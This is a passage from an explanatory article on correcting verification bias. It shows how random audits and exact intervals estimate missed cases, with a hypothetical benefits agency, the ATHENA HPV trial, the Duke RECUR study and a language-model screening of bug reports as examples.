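The range of 8% to 89% is wide, but it rules out some claims, such as that the agency's reviewers catch 95% of wrong flags. It holds without a statistical model, as long as the panel's verdicts are correct. It describes only these 1,000 flags, so a prediction of next year's rate would also have to allow for chance.

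An agency can narrow the range by restricting $k$ to plausible values. If it can defend a $k$ between 1 and 10, the capture rate lies between 21% and 65%.

Encouraging more appeals can also shrink the range. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the claimants with upheld flags received a clearer letter, and their appeals exposed 40 misses. The other half should contain about as many, so the total would be at least about 80 and the capture rate at most about 50%. This lowers only the upper limit, because the number of wrongly refused claimants who still didn't appeal remains unknown.

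### Selection models and the EM algorithm

Kosinski and Barnhart also proposed a method that gives a single estimate. It describes the data with three logistic regressions:

$$P(V,T,D\mid X)=P(D\mid X)\;P(T\mid D,X)\;P(V\mid T,D,X)$$

One part of the model predicts who has the disease from the recorded facts $X$, a second predicts the test result, and a third predicts who gets verified. Because the third part can depend on whether the person has the disease, the model allows for MNAR data. Statisticians call this a *selection model*.

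The difficulty is that nobody knows $D$ for the unverified patients. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm gets round this by alternating between guessing $D$ and refitting the regressions. Arifin and Yusof describe the steps:

1. Enter each verified patient once, and each unverified patient twice, once as having the disease and once as not having it.
2. Give each unverified patient's two entries weights that add up to 1. A patient who has a 30% chance of disease under the current model gets weights of 0.3 and 0.7.
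3. Fit the three regressions to the weighted data.
4. Use the new regressions to recalculate the weights, and repeat until the results hardly change.

The second regression then supplies the sensitivity and specificity.

The algorithm finds the parameter values that fit the data best, but many different values may fit equally well. With no recorded facts, the data consist of six counts, because patients with each of the two test results are either verified with the disease, verified without it or unverified. Once we know the total, only five of these counts can vary freely. Five counts aren't enough to determine the seven numbers in a full description: the prevalence, the sensitivity, the specificity and a chance of verification for each of the four combinations of disease and test result. Zhou's method works because the analyst supplies two more numbers, $k_1$ and $k_0$.

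Because of this, the algorithm returns whatever number of misses the analyst starts it with, as the upheld flags in the benefits example show. If it starts from 20 misses, half of which led to an appeal, it calculates that 10 of the 870 unappealed flags are wrong. Adding the 10 that the panel found gives 20 again, so it stops. If it starts from 300 misses, 3.3% of which led to an appeal, it calculates that 290 of the 870 are wrong, adds the same 10, and stops at 300.

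This problem seems to affect a published result. Arifin and Yusof applied the method to the heart-scan data without any recorded facts and got a sensitivity of 71%, compared with 82% from Begg–Greenes. Their figures imply that disease changes the odds of verification by the same factor whether the scan is positive or negative. That reduces the seven unknowns to six, still one more than the data can determine.

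Their estimates also imply that, among people with a positive scan, 21% of those with coronary disease would have gone on to angiography, compared with 47% of those without it. One would expect doctors to send people with disease for angiography more often, not less. A model in which disease triples the odds of angiography would fit all 2,688 patients exactly as well and give a sensitivity of 88%, which is outside the published 95% interval of 62% to 80%. That interval is also narrower than the Begg–Greenes interval, which can't be right for a method that assumes less.

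Alonzo notes that these models require recorded facts about the patients or more than one diagnostic test. Adding one fact with two values, such as whether a patient is 60 or over, doubles the number of counts and leaves ten that can vary freely. Without interactions, the regressions have only nine parameters. The data can then determine all nine, but only because the analyst has assumed, for example, that disease affects the odds of verification equally in younger and older patients.

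When Arifin and Yusof added age, the sensitivity estimate stayed at 71%, but its interval widened to 51% to 89%. The interval for the negative predictive value ran from 9% to 94%, so the data contain very little information about the parameters that matter most. Ünal and Burgut later replaced the three regressions with neural networks, but a more flexible model needs more information to estimate.

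This also explains an apparent disagreement about whether anyone can test the MAR assumption. Alonzo suggests checking whether disease has a non-zero coefficient in the verification regression, while de Groot and colleagues state that analysts can't distinguish MAR from MNAR using the observed data. The test is valid if the rest of the model is correct. But a non-zero coefficient could reflect either selective verification or an omitted interaction, and an analyst can't tell which from the data.

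### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called the prior, and updates it with the data. The agency can state how likely it considers each value of $k$ instead of choosing a single one. Suppose the agency thinks $k$ is most likely around 3 and is 95% sure it lies between 1 and 9. If we ignore chance variation in the 30 appeals, the capture rate would be about 38%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 63%.

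Most of that interval's width comes from the prior. With a hundred times as many claims and appeals in the same proportions, the interval would still run from 21% to 63%, because the extra appeals would add no information about $k$. The records do exclude extreme values, such as a $k$ above 44.5, which would require more than 100% of the misses to have led to an appeal. But no sensible prior would have given such values much weight.

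In 2006, Martinez and colleagues put priors on Zhou's two ratios. Arifin and Yusof report that these priors were Beta distributions, which cover only values between 0 and 1. For appeals, where the ratio could easily be 5 or 10, an analyst would need a distribution without that upper limit. Martinez and colleagues also based their priors for sensitivity and specificity on the Begg–Greenes estimates, which assume that both ratios are 1. This pulls the answer towards the assumption the method is meant to relax.

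Buzoianu and Kadane (2008) instead put priors on the coefficients of the three regressions. With priors, the model can produce an answer even when the data can't determine every parameter, so an analyst should try several priors and report how much the result changes. If reasonable priors give capture rates from 20% to 80%, the agency needs better evidence, such as a random sample of the flags that nobody appealed.

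Hajivandi and colleagues (2018) dealt with studies in which nobody verifies any negatives, as when an agency never checks upheld flags. Their method needs a prior for how common the disease is, which for the benefits agency would be the share of all 1,000 flags that are wrong. Since the panel knows of 80 wrong flags among the overturned ones, a share of 10% would mean a capture rate of 80%, a share of 20% would mean 40%, and a share of 40% would mean 20%. An agency might take this share from the algorithm's validation report, but if that report counts upheld flags as right, it leaves out the same misses the agency is trying to estimate.

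## Random verification of a sample of negatives

The corrections in the previous sections all depend on a judgement about why somebody checked some upheld flags and not others. An agency can avoid that judgement by randomly selecting which upheld flags to check, because a flag's chance of selection then can't depend on whether it is wrong.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues call the verdicts that remain unknown in such a design "missing by study design". They consider the design efficient when the condition is rare, as in screening.

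### Why a lottery makes the data missing at random

Suppose the agency in the invented benefits example has a computer pick 150 of the 900 upheld flags at random, and the expert panel examines all 150. Wrong and right flags have the same chance of selection:

$$P(V=1\mid\text{wrong, upheld})=P(V=1\mid\text{right, upheld})=\frac{150}{900}$$

This is the MAR assumption, and it holds because of how the agency chose the flags, so Zhou's ratio $k$, which compares the two chances, is exactly 1. For the appeals, $k$ was unknown and could have been 1 or 20.

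Flags don't all need the same chance of being audited. The agency can audit complex claims more heavily than simple ones, as in the earlier stratified audit, if it gives every flag some chance of selection and records that chance. But the selection has to be random, because the first 150 files in the archive, or all the upheld flags from one week in March, might differ from the rest in ways that nobody has recorded.

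The agency selects flags at random by lottery, but if the panel can't reach a verdict on some of them, the remaining verdicts may not be a random sample.

### Estimating the total from the sample

The standard estimator dates from a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Let $D_i$ be 1 if upheld flag $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, let $V_i$ be 1 if the lottery selects it, and let $\pi_i$ be its chance of selection. The estimated number of misses among $N$ upheld flags is

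$$\widehat M=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{V_iD_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each wrong flag in the sample counts as $1/\pi_i$ flags. Since $V_i$ is 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the average of $V_i/\pi_i$ over all possible draws is 1. The average of $\widehat M$ is therefore the sum of the $D_i$, the true number of misses. This requires no model of why reviewers make mistakes, because only the draw is treated as random.

When the agency samples $m$ flags, each with the same chance of selection, and finds $c$ wrong, the estimate is $\widehat M=Nc/m$. The Begg–Greenes correction uses the same arithmetic but requires assuming that the verified flags are typical.

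The number of wrong flags in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. With $\hat p=c/m$, this leads to the variance estimate

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\widehat M)=N^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{m-1}$$

The factor $1-m/N$ is the finite-population correction. It shrinks as the sample covers more of the upheld flags and reaches zero when the panel has examined all of them.

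The panel has checked every overturned flag, so the number of correct overturns, $a$, is known, and only $\widehat M$ is uncertain. The capture rate is $a/(a+\widehat M)$, and its odds are $a/\widehat M$. An interval for the logarithm of the odds (the logit) is

$$\log\frac{a}{\widehat M}\;\pm\;1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\widehat M)}}{\widehat M}$$

Converting the two ends back to percentages gives an interval that can't go below 0% or above 100%.

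### Auditing 150 of the 900 upheld flags

Suppose the panel finds that 12 of the 150 sampled flags are wrong. Each sampled flag represents 6 upheld flags, so the estimate is 72 misses, with a standard error of about 18. The estimated capture rate is 80/152, or 53%, with an interval of 40% to 65%.

| Method | Evidence about upheld flags | Estimated misses | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 30 appeals | 10 | 89% |
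| Begg–Greenes | 30 appeals, assumed typical | 300 | 21% (12% to 30%) |
| Test ignorance region | 30 appeals, nothing assumed | 10 to 880 | 8% to 89% |
| Random audit | 150 flags chosen by lottery | 72 | 53% (40% to 65%) |

The complete-case and Begg–Greenes estimates are far outside the audit's interval. The audit also rules out the two invented processes that fitted the agency's records equally well. A sample of 150 would contain about 3 wrong flags under process A, which has 20 misses, and about 53 under process B, which has 320 misses.

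The audit can also estimate how selective the appeals were. If there are 72 misses and claimants appealed 10 of them, the appeal rate is about 14% for misses and 2.4% for correctly upheld flags, so $k$ is about 6. An agency might use this estimate to interpret appeals in later months, although $k$ could change if the appeals procedure changed.

The agency should count the 10 known misses from the appeals once each and draw its random sample from the other 870 flags. Adding the 30 appealed flags to the random sample would make the capture rate too low, because a third of them were wrong, a much higher share than among the randomly drawn flags. If none of the appealed flags came up in the draw, the panel would have 22 wrong flags among 180, which scales up to 110 misses and a capture rate of 42%.

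The interval of 40% to 65% applies only to these 1,000 flags. An agency estimating how the same reviewers would do on next year's flags also has to allow for chance differences between years. The Begg–Greenes variance formula does this and, calculated on the logit scale, gives an interval of 38% to 67%.

### How many flags to audit

Naaktgeboren and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no method existed for calculating in advance how many negatives to sample. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) provides one, although it also cites sample-size work from as early as 2009. Researchers using the method guess the share of negatives that are misses, calculate the interval that each sample size would produce, and choose the smallest sample that gives a narrow enough interval.

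If the agency guesses that 8% of its upheld flags are wrong, the calculation gives:

| Upheld flags audited | Wrong flags expected | Expected interval for the capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 31% to 73% |
| 100 | 8 | 37% to 68% |
| 150 | 12 | 40% to 65% |
| 300 | 24 | 45% to 60% |
| 600 | 48 | 49% to 57% |

An agency needs to audit about 210 flags to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. If the guess of 8% is wrong, the interval will be wider or narrower than planned, but the estimate will still be valid.

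Precision depends mostly on how many wrong flags the panel finds. The relative error in the number of misses is roughly $1/\sqrt{c}$, so an agency whose reviewers miss very little needs a much larger sample. (If the sample contains only a few misses, or none, this interval becomes unreliable.)

### Errors in claims that the algorithm never flagged

The 150 audits give no information about the 9,000 claims that the algorithm didn't flag. Suppose the panel also examines 300 of those, again chosen by lottery, and finds 3 with a real problem. Each of the 3 represents 30 unflagged claims, so the algorithm missed an estimated 90 problem claims.

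The algorithm has then made about 242 errors:

| Algorithm's error | Estimated number | Corrected by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag, overturned | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong flag, upheld | 72 | 0 |
| Problem claim, never flagged | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 242 | 80 |

Reviewers corrected 80 of the 242, or 33%. This whole-system capture rate measures how well human review protects against the algorithm's errors, so it includes the 90 claims that reviewers never saw. The reviewers' own capture rate, which excludes those claims, is 53%.

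Even perfect reviewers would have corrected only 152 of the 242 errors, or 63%. To correct more, the agency would have to change the algorithm or send some unflagged claims for review. The two rates can also change independently. If the agency made the algorithm flag fewer claims, reviewers might still catch 53% of the wrong flags while more problem claims went unflagged.

Neither rate includes the errors that reviewers introduce. They overturned 20 correct flags, so about 182 errors remain after review (72 + 90 + 20), a net reduction of 25%. These totals also give equal weight to refusing an honest claim and paying a bad one, which an agency may not want to do.

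The whole-system rate is much less precise because it depends on only 3 problem claims. The same method gives an interval of about 20% to 49%. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged claims, so auditing more upheld flags would hardly narrow the interval.

### The ATHENA cervical screening trial

ATHENA, a US trial of cervical cancer screening, verified a random sample of negatives. It enrolled 47,208 women at 61 clinics between May 2008 and August 2009. Each woman was tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and had cytology, in which a laboratory checks a cervical sample for abnormal cells. The reference standard was colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, with biopsies.

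*The ATHENA human papillomavirus study* (Wright, Stoler and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial that invited women with abnormal cytology for colposcopy, as well as women aged 25 or over with normal cytology and a positive HPV test. The trial also invited a random sample of about one in 35 women aged 25 or over who were negative on both tests. Of the 1,041 women selected for this sample, 895 had the examination.

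*Performance of carcinogenic human papillomavirus (HPV) testing and HPV16 or HPV18 genotyping* (*Lancet Oncology*, 2011) reports crude results for women aged 25 or over who had colposcopy. Of these women, 274 had severe precancerous changes or cancer. The HPV test had been positive in 252 of the 274, and cytology had been abnormal in 146. The trial examined most women with a positive result but under 3% of those negative on both tests, so these are complete-case figures.

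The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published corrected figures when it approved the test for first-line screening. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2014) uses the unexamined women's test results and age to estimate how many cases colposcopy would have found among them.

| Sensitivity for severe changes or cancer | Crude | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| HPV test | 92.0% | about 75% |
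| Cytology | 53.3% | 42.6% |

(The 75% is a calculation from FDA's estimates of the risk for each test result. FDA itself reports 58.3%, but for a strategy that sends only some HPV-positive women straight to colposcopy. Comparing that with the crude 92.0% would exaggerate the correction.)

The correction lowers both figures, but the HPV test stays well ahead. The HPV strategy was also ahead over three years of follow-up, with an adjusted sensitivity of 76.1% compared with 47.8% for cytology (Wright, Stoler and colleagues, 2015, *Primary cervical cancer screening with human papillomavirus*).

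The correction can be much larger in a group where nearly all the missed cases are among unexamined women. Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST* gives results for women of 30 or over with normal cytology, using a definition of disease broadened to include moderate changes. Correction lowered the HPV test's sensitivity from 83.2% to 34.5% and raised its specificity from 60.4% to 93.6%. About 28,000 women in this group had also tested negative on the HPV tests used for selection, and random selection picked only 886 of them, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011).

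ATHENA also shows that such a correction can depend on very few cases. Colposcopy found severe changes or cancer in 22 women with a negative HPV test, and FDA's risk estimates imply about 99 such cases in all. Only 9 of the 22 women also had normal cytology, and some of those 9 were probably examined because an older HPV test was positive. FDA's breakdown by age is consistent with the random sample having contributed just two cases, both in women aged 40 or over and each representing about 40 women.

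The FDA therefore gives a wide interval for the risk in HPV-negative women, from 0.05% to 0.60%. The HPV test's sensitivity would be 94% at the low end of that interval and 58% at the high end. The crude sensitivity of 92.0% is just within this range, so the sample suggests that the crude figure is too high but doesn't rule it out.

### The Duke study of health-record algorithms

Tang and colleagues studied algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Researchers often check all the patients such an algorithm flags but few or none of the others. Tang and colleagues instead propose reviewing every positive and a simple random sample of negatives, then using the estimator and interval described above.

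They first tested this on simulated groups of 3,000 patients. They ran 2,000 simulations of each of 162 scenarios that differed in how common the condition was, how accurate the algorithm was, whether its misses were concentrated among certain patients, and how many records reviewers read. On average, the complete-case estimate of sensitivity was 13 percentage points too high, and the estimate of specificity was 38 points too low.

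When the analysis accounted for the sampling design, the average error in sensitivity was about half a percentage point, and the other measures had almost no error. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

The small remaining error in sensitivity arises because the estimated number of misses is in the denominator. That number is right on average, but an undercount raises the estimated sensitivity more than an equally large overcount lowers it. If the benefits panel had found 6 wrong flags instead of 12, the estimated sensitivity would have been 16 points higher, whereas finding 18 would have made it only 10 points lower.

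The team then applied the method to an algorithm called RECUR, which looks for signs that breast cancer has returned. Four reviewers read the records of all 3,336 eligible patients, so the team knew the algorithm's true accuracy and could repeat the sampling 500 times to see how well it worked. Patients without enough follow-up dropped out of each analysis. These are the results for simple random sampling:

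| Years since diagnosis | Patients | Negatives sampled | True sensitivity | Average estimate | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 45% to 87% |
| 4 | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 49% to 94% |
| 5 | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 56% to 85% |

The averages are close to the truth, and about 97% of the intervals for sensitivity contained it. But a real study draws only one sample, and a single estimate could easily be 15 or 20 points off. In the three-year analysis, the algorithm missed about 40 recurrences among nearly 2,400 negatives, so a sample of 125 would contain only about two of them. An agency with a similarly low rate of misses would have the same problem.

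The intervals for specificity and overall accuracy were less reliable at four years, when they contained the true value in only 88% to 90% of samples. RECUR is also only one algorithm in one health system. This limits the study's findings about where to direct the reviews more than it limits the basic estimator, which is justified by random selection.

### Directing the audit towards likely misses

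A simple random audit spends most of its effort on flags that are very unlikely to be wrong. If an agency knows roughly where the misses are, it can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits. *Neyman allocation* divides $m$ audits among groups of flags so as to minimise the variance of the total:

$$m_h=m\times\frac{N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_k N_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of upheld flags in group $h$ and $p_h$ is the share of them that are wrong. A group gets more audits if it is large or if its verdicts are hard to predict.

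In the earlier stratified example, 30% of the 200 complex claims and 1.7% of the 700 simple ones were wrong. The formula assigns about 75 of the 150 audits to each type. This narrows the expected interval for the capture rate from 40%–65% to 44%–61%. A simple random audit would need about 250 flags to match that.

The catch is that the agency needs to know $p_h$ before it starts. Tang and colleagues' optional extension uses part of the audit as a pilot to find out. It works like this:

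1. The panel examines a simple random pilot sample.
2. An analyst estimates the share wrong in each group, adding half a miss to the count and one case to the total, so that a group with no misses in the pilot doesn't appear perfect.
3. The analyst compares the variance expected from continuing at random with the variance expected from Neyman allocation.
4. If the first is more than 1.1 times the second, the remaining audits follow Neyman allocation. Otherwise they continue at random.

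Suppose a pilot of 50 flags contains 11 complex claims, 3 of them wrong, and 39 simple ones, 1 of them wrong. The adjusted shares are 29% (3.5/12) and 3.75% (1.5/40). The variance ratio is about 1.4, so the agency switches. Of the remaining 100 audits, 41 go to complex claims and 59 to simple ones.

The final estimate has to allow for the fact that the pilot determined where the later audits went. It combines two estimates:

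$$\widehat M=\lambda\,\widehat M_{\text{pilot}}+(1-\lambda)\,\widehat M_{\text{seq}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{m_1(N-m)}{m(N-m_1)}$$

The estimate $\widehat M_{\text{pilot}}$ scales up the misses found in the pilot of $m_1$ flags alone. The estimate $\widehat M_{\text{seq}}$ counts each of the pilot's misses once and uses the later audits to estimate the misses among the flags outside the pilot. Both are right on average, and $\lambda$ depends only on numbers that the agency fixed in advance, so the combination is right on average too.

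If the later audits find 12 wrong flags among the 41 complex claims and 1 among the 59 simple ones, the pilot estimate is 72 misses and the sequential estimate is about 71. With $\lambda$ at 0.29, the estimate is 71.

In the Duke study's simulations, adaptive allocation reduced typical errors and interval widths by only about 4% when the misses were strongly concentrated among high-risk patients. It helped most when the condition was also common, and it made almost no difference when the risk score contained no information about where the misses were.

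In the breast cancer data, the procedure was slightly better than simple random sampling at four years but slightly worse on most measures at three and five. With a pilot of 75, it switched to Neyman allocation in 12%, 23% and 46% of samples at three, four and five years. Even perfect knowledge of where the misses were would have given variance ratios of only 1.08, 1.19 and 1.24. The hypothetical benefits example has a ratio of nearly 2 because five sixths of its misses are in less than a quarter of its flags.

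Tang and colleagues therefore treat simple random sampling as the default. An agency that plans to group flags by the algorithm's score has another reason for caution, since wrong flags can have high scores. A poor grouping wastes audits but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the agency audits some cases from every group. If the agency stopped auditing simple claims altogether, it would have no estimate for them.

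### Selected flags that the panel can't resolve

Some of the selected files will be missing or incomplete, and some claimants won't answer the panel's questions. Suppose the panel reaches a verdict on 140 of the 150 flags and finds 12 misses. If the other 10 flags have the same miss rate, there are about 77 misses in total and the capture rate is 51%. If none of the 10 are misses, the rate is 53%, and if all 10 are, it is 38%. Losing 7% of the sample therefore adds up to 15 percentage points of uncertainty to the uncertainty from random sampling.

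Replacing a missing file with the next available one keeps the sample at 150 but hides the problem, because the replacement comes from the flags that are easy to resolve. It is better to keep looking for the original files and to publish the range of estimates that any files never found could produce.

Sensitivity estimates become somewhat less accurate even when missed cases are only slightly more likely to be verified than other negatives. Tang and colleagues reran their simulations with the odds of verification after the pilot 1.2 times as high for missed cases as for other negatives. The sensitivity estimates fell, and fewer of the intervals contained the true value. If the same odds ratio applied to the whole benefits audit, the 72 misses would be estimated at about 85, and the capture rate at 48% instead of 53%.

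In ATHENA, 14% of the women selected for colposcopy didn't have it. The women and the examining doctors didn't learn the test results until after the colposcopy, so a woman couldn't base her decision to attend on her result. Attendance was 86% in each group, whether the women had abnormal cytology, normal cytology with a positive HPV test, or negative results on both tests. The women who stayed away may still have differed from those who attended in other ways, such as whether they had symptoms.

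### What reviewers and the panel know about the audit

The agency should draw the sample after reviewers have made their decisions. If reviewers know in advance which decisions the panel will examine, they can take more care over those, and the sample will no longer represent their ordinary work.

Reviewers may still take more care in general because they know that the agency audits upheld flags. If the audit is permanent, this extra care is part of normal review and doesn't introduce error into the estimate. But the estimate would no longer apply if the agency ended the audit. A permanent audit would also give reviewers less reason to uphold doubtful flags just to avoid scrutiny.

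The panel should not know what the reviewer decided, either. In another ATHENA experiment, laboratories reread 976 cytology slides from women with certain HPV types, this time knowing the HPV result. Among slides from women with moderate or worse changes, the share they called abnormal rose from 43.5% to 56.5%. Among the other slides, it rose from 20.4% to 26.5%. Both shares rose by a factor of 1.3, so the readers had become more willing to call any slide abnormal.

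A panel that knows a reviewer upheld a flag might also be more likely to agree with the reviewer. The agency can prevent this by removing the reviewer's decision from the files and mixing upheld flags with overturned ones, which the panel has to examine anyway.

### Auditing closed cases

Random verification is easier to justify for benefit claims than for many medical tests. In ATHENA, women with two negative results had a colposcopy and, if the doctor saw nothing abnormal, usually a biopsy as well. An audit of upheld flags takes place after the reviewer has closed the case, so no claimant loses a review, and those selected by lottery get an extra one from the panel. If the panel finds that the agency wrongly refused a claim, the agency can pay it.

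Auditing unflagged claims could be less welcome, because the agency has already paid those claimants and might ask for the money back. The agency needs to decide before the audit what it will do about any overpayments it finds.

The audit of upheld flags also gives the agency an obligation that it didn't have before, or could at least ignore. After paying the 12 claimants whose wrong flags the panel found, the agency has good evidence that it still owes money to about 60 others, but it doesn't know who most of them are. If most misses are in complex claims, as in the stratified example, re-examining all 200 complex claims would find most of these people.

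## When the audit finds few misses

In the invented benefits example, the random audit checked 150 of the 900 upheld flags and found 12 misses. Scaled up to all 900, that is an estimated 72 misses, which gives a capture rate of 53%. One miss more or less in the audit would have changed that rate by about 2 percentage points.

If the reviewers had been much better and the panel had found only one miss, the estimate would have been 6 misses and a capture rate of 93%. If the random draw had skipped that flag, the estimated capture rate would have been 100%. A single miss changes the estimate more in a smaller audit, because it represents more flags. With 30 randomly drawn flags instead of 150, one miss would lower the estimated capture rate from 100% to 73%.

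### How one patient can change the answer

Cronin and Vickers examine this weakness in their 2008 simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They start with a hypothetical screening programme of 500 people. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer.

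The uncorrected sensitivity is 91%. The Begg–Greenes correction lowers it to 57%, because each of the 5 missed cancers counts as ten. Changing only the number of cancers among those 40 biopsies gives these results:

| Missed cancers found | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

Chance could easily produce changes of this size. The 95% interval for a rate of 5 in 40 runs from 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity between about 38% and 80%.

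For their main simulations, Cronin and Vickers created a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. The test gave a numerical result, so they measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, whose true value was 0.750. They verified 10% of the participants, and the chance of verification rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test results to 34% in the highest. This chance depended only on the test result, so the MAR assumption held exactly.

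Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected area averaged 0.758, so the correction had little bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 0.577, barely better than chance, to 0.860. With everyone verified, the range was 0.728 to 0.774. By the paper's calculation, the partially verified study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

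Unequal weights contribute to the scatter. A verified person in the lowest tenth represents about 170 people, so a single diseased person there can change the estimate substantially. Among five repetitions on the same simulated data, one with 4 missed cases gave an area of 0.852, and another with 2 gave 0.550.

Verifying more people doesn't help if the checks are poorly distributed. When Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of participants but almost nobody in the lowest three tenths, their intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. The figure was 93% when they verified 10% but spread the checks much more evenly.

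### The same problem in published studies

Cronin and Vickers also looked at published corrections. A 2004 study of HPV tests on swabs that women collected themselves reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had a colposcopy, and none of those 122 who tested negative for HPV had the disease. A single case among them would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%. The study gave no confidence interval.

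A study of PSA tests reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 for men under 60, after correcting for verification bias. The study found no cancers among the about 2,300 men with a PSA below 0.9 ng/ml. Finding one would have lowered the corrected area to roughly 0.78, and data from a trial that offered biopsies regardless of PSA suggest that well over 100 of these men had cancer.

The correction was much steadier in a heart-scan study of 14,273 patients, because it had found 32 missed cases. The published sensitivity was 65%. Cronin and Vickers estimate that it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40. (The Begg–Greenes formula on its own would give slightly larger changes, to about 70% and 60%.)

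A confidence interval should show this fragility, but the usual ones fail when the audit finds no misses. If the data contain no missed cases, no bootstrap resample can contain any. The standard variance formula for a random audit fails too, because $\hat p$ is zero and so is the variance. The agency would publish a capture rate of exactly 100% with no margin of error. Adding half a miss, as penalised imputation in effect does, would give an estimated 3 misses and a capture rate of 96%, but that figure comes from the choice of a half rather than from anything the audit found.

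### What a clean audit proves

An exact calculation avoids this problem. If $K$ of the $N$ upheld flags are misses, the chance that a random sample of $m$ flags contains none of them is

$$P(\text{no misses found})=\binom{N-K}{m}\bigg/\binom{N}{m}$$

Tang and colleagues use this formula when an audit finds no misses. The upper limit on the number of misses is the largest $K$ for which the chance of finding none is still at least 2.5%, which gives the top of a two-sided 95% interval. If an audit checks 150 of 900 flags and finds no misses, the limit is 19, so the capture rate could be as low as 80/99, or 81%. Process A from the earlier comparison has 20 misses, and an audit of this size would find none of them about one time in 40.

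The same approach works when the panel finds a few misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, define the upper limit as the largest number of misses for which finding so few, or fewer, would still have at least the chosen probability. For the benefits audit, the exact intervals are these:

| Misses found in 150 flags | Estimated capture rate | 95% interval |
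|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 81% to 100% |
| 1 | 93% | 73% to 99% |
| 2 | 87% | 67% to 98% |

A quick approximation for a clean audit is the *rule of three*. If a share $p$ of a very large pool are misses, a sample of $m$ contains none with probability $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/m}\le\frac{\ln 20}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

If the panel examines 150 of the 900 flags and finds no misses, the rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/150, or 2%, which is 18 of the 900. The exact limit is lower, at 16, because it accounts for the panel having already examined a sixth of the flags.

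Other evidence can narrow the range. In the running example, appeals had already revealed 10 misses, so the capture rate can't be above 89% even if the audit finds no misses. The two findings would be consistent, because with exactly 10 misses among the 900 flags, a random sample of 150 would contain none of them about one time in six.

Showing that reviewers miss very little requires a large audit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid audit that can rule out $K$ misses in a pool of $N$ cases must examine a number of cases roughly proportional to $N/K$. Neither selecting cases more cleverly nor examining every overturned flag avoids this requirement. To show with 95% confidence that its reviewers catch at least 95% of wrong flags, the benefits agency would have to rule out 5 or more misses, which requires auditing 405 of the 900 upheld flags and finding no misses.

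Pooling several audits is more practical. Suppose the agency handles the same number of claims each quarter, audits 150 of the 900 upheld flags every time, and finds no misses all year. The upper limit for the year is still about 20 misses, because the limit depends mainly on the fraction of flags that the panel examines. But reviewers have correctly overturned 320 flags instead of 80, so the capture rate for the year is at least 94%.

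A low upper limit on the rate of misses is also compatible with a poor capture rate. If 1% of all cases have the condition and an audit establishes that at most 0.5% of all cases are misses, half of the cases with the condition could still have been missed. Similarly, if an audit of 300 of the 9,000 claims that the algorithm never flagged found no problems, there could still be nearly 90 problem claims among the 9,000, about as many as the agency estimated when its panel found 3.

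All these limits assume that the agency decides what it is auditing before it sees the verdicts. Suppose the panel finds two misses and the reviewers correct similar cases. If the agency then uses the rest of the same sample to certify the corrected decisions, the limit no longer holds. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend drawing a fresh sample instead.

### Four missed reports in a sample of 600

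*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) had to interpret an audit with very few findings. The study examined a type of bug in which software that runs AI models loses track of where data are stored or when they are ready. Language models screened the 7,509 public reports collected for the study and excluded 6,729. People reviewed the other 780 and confirmed 264 as relevant.

To estimate what the screening missed, two people independently examined a random sample of 600 excluded reports without seeing the models' decisions. They found 4 relevant ones. Each represents about 11 reports, so the estimate is 45 missed reports, with an exact 95% interval of 14 to 111. The screening's recall (sensitivity) is therefore 264/309, or about 85%, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

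Li and colleagues had required at least 95% of the exclusions to be correct, and the screening easily passed with 99.3%. But this figure is a negative predictive value, and it is high mostly because relevant reports are rare. The models could still have missed nearly three in ten of the relevant reports.

They drew the 600 reports as three samples of 200, which contained 0, 3 and 1 relevant reports. If they had stopped after the first sample, they would have estimated recall at 100%. The second sample alone would have given 72%, and the third 89%. The two reviewers also disagreed about 8 of the 600 reports before discussing them, twice as many as the 4 they finally counted as relevant. Outsiders can't re-examine those judgements, because the public release includes neither the sample lists nor the individual decisions.

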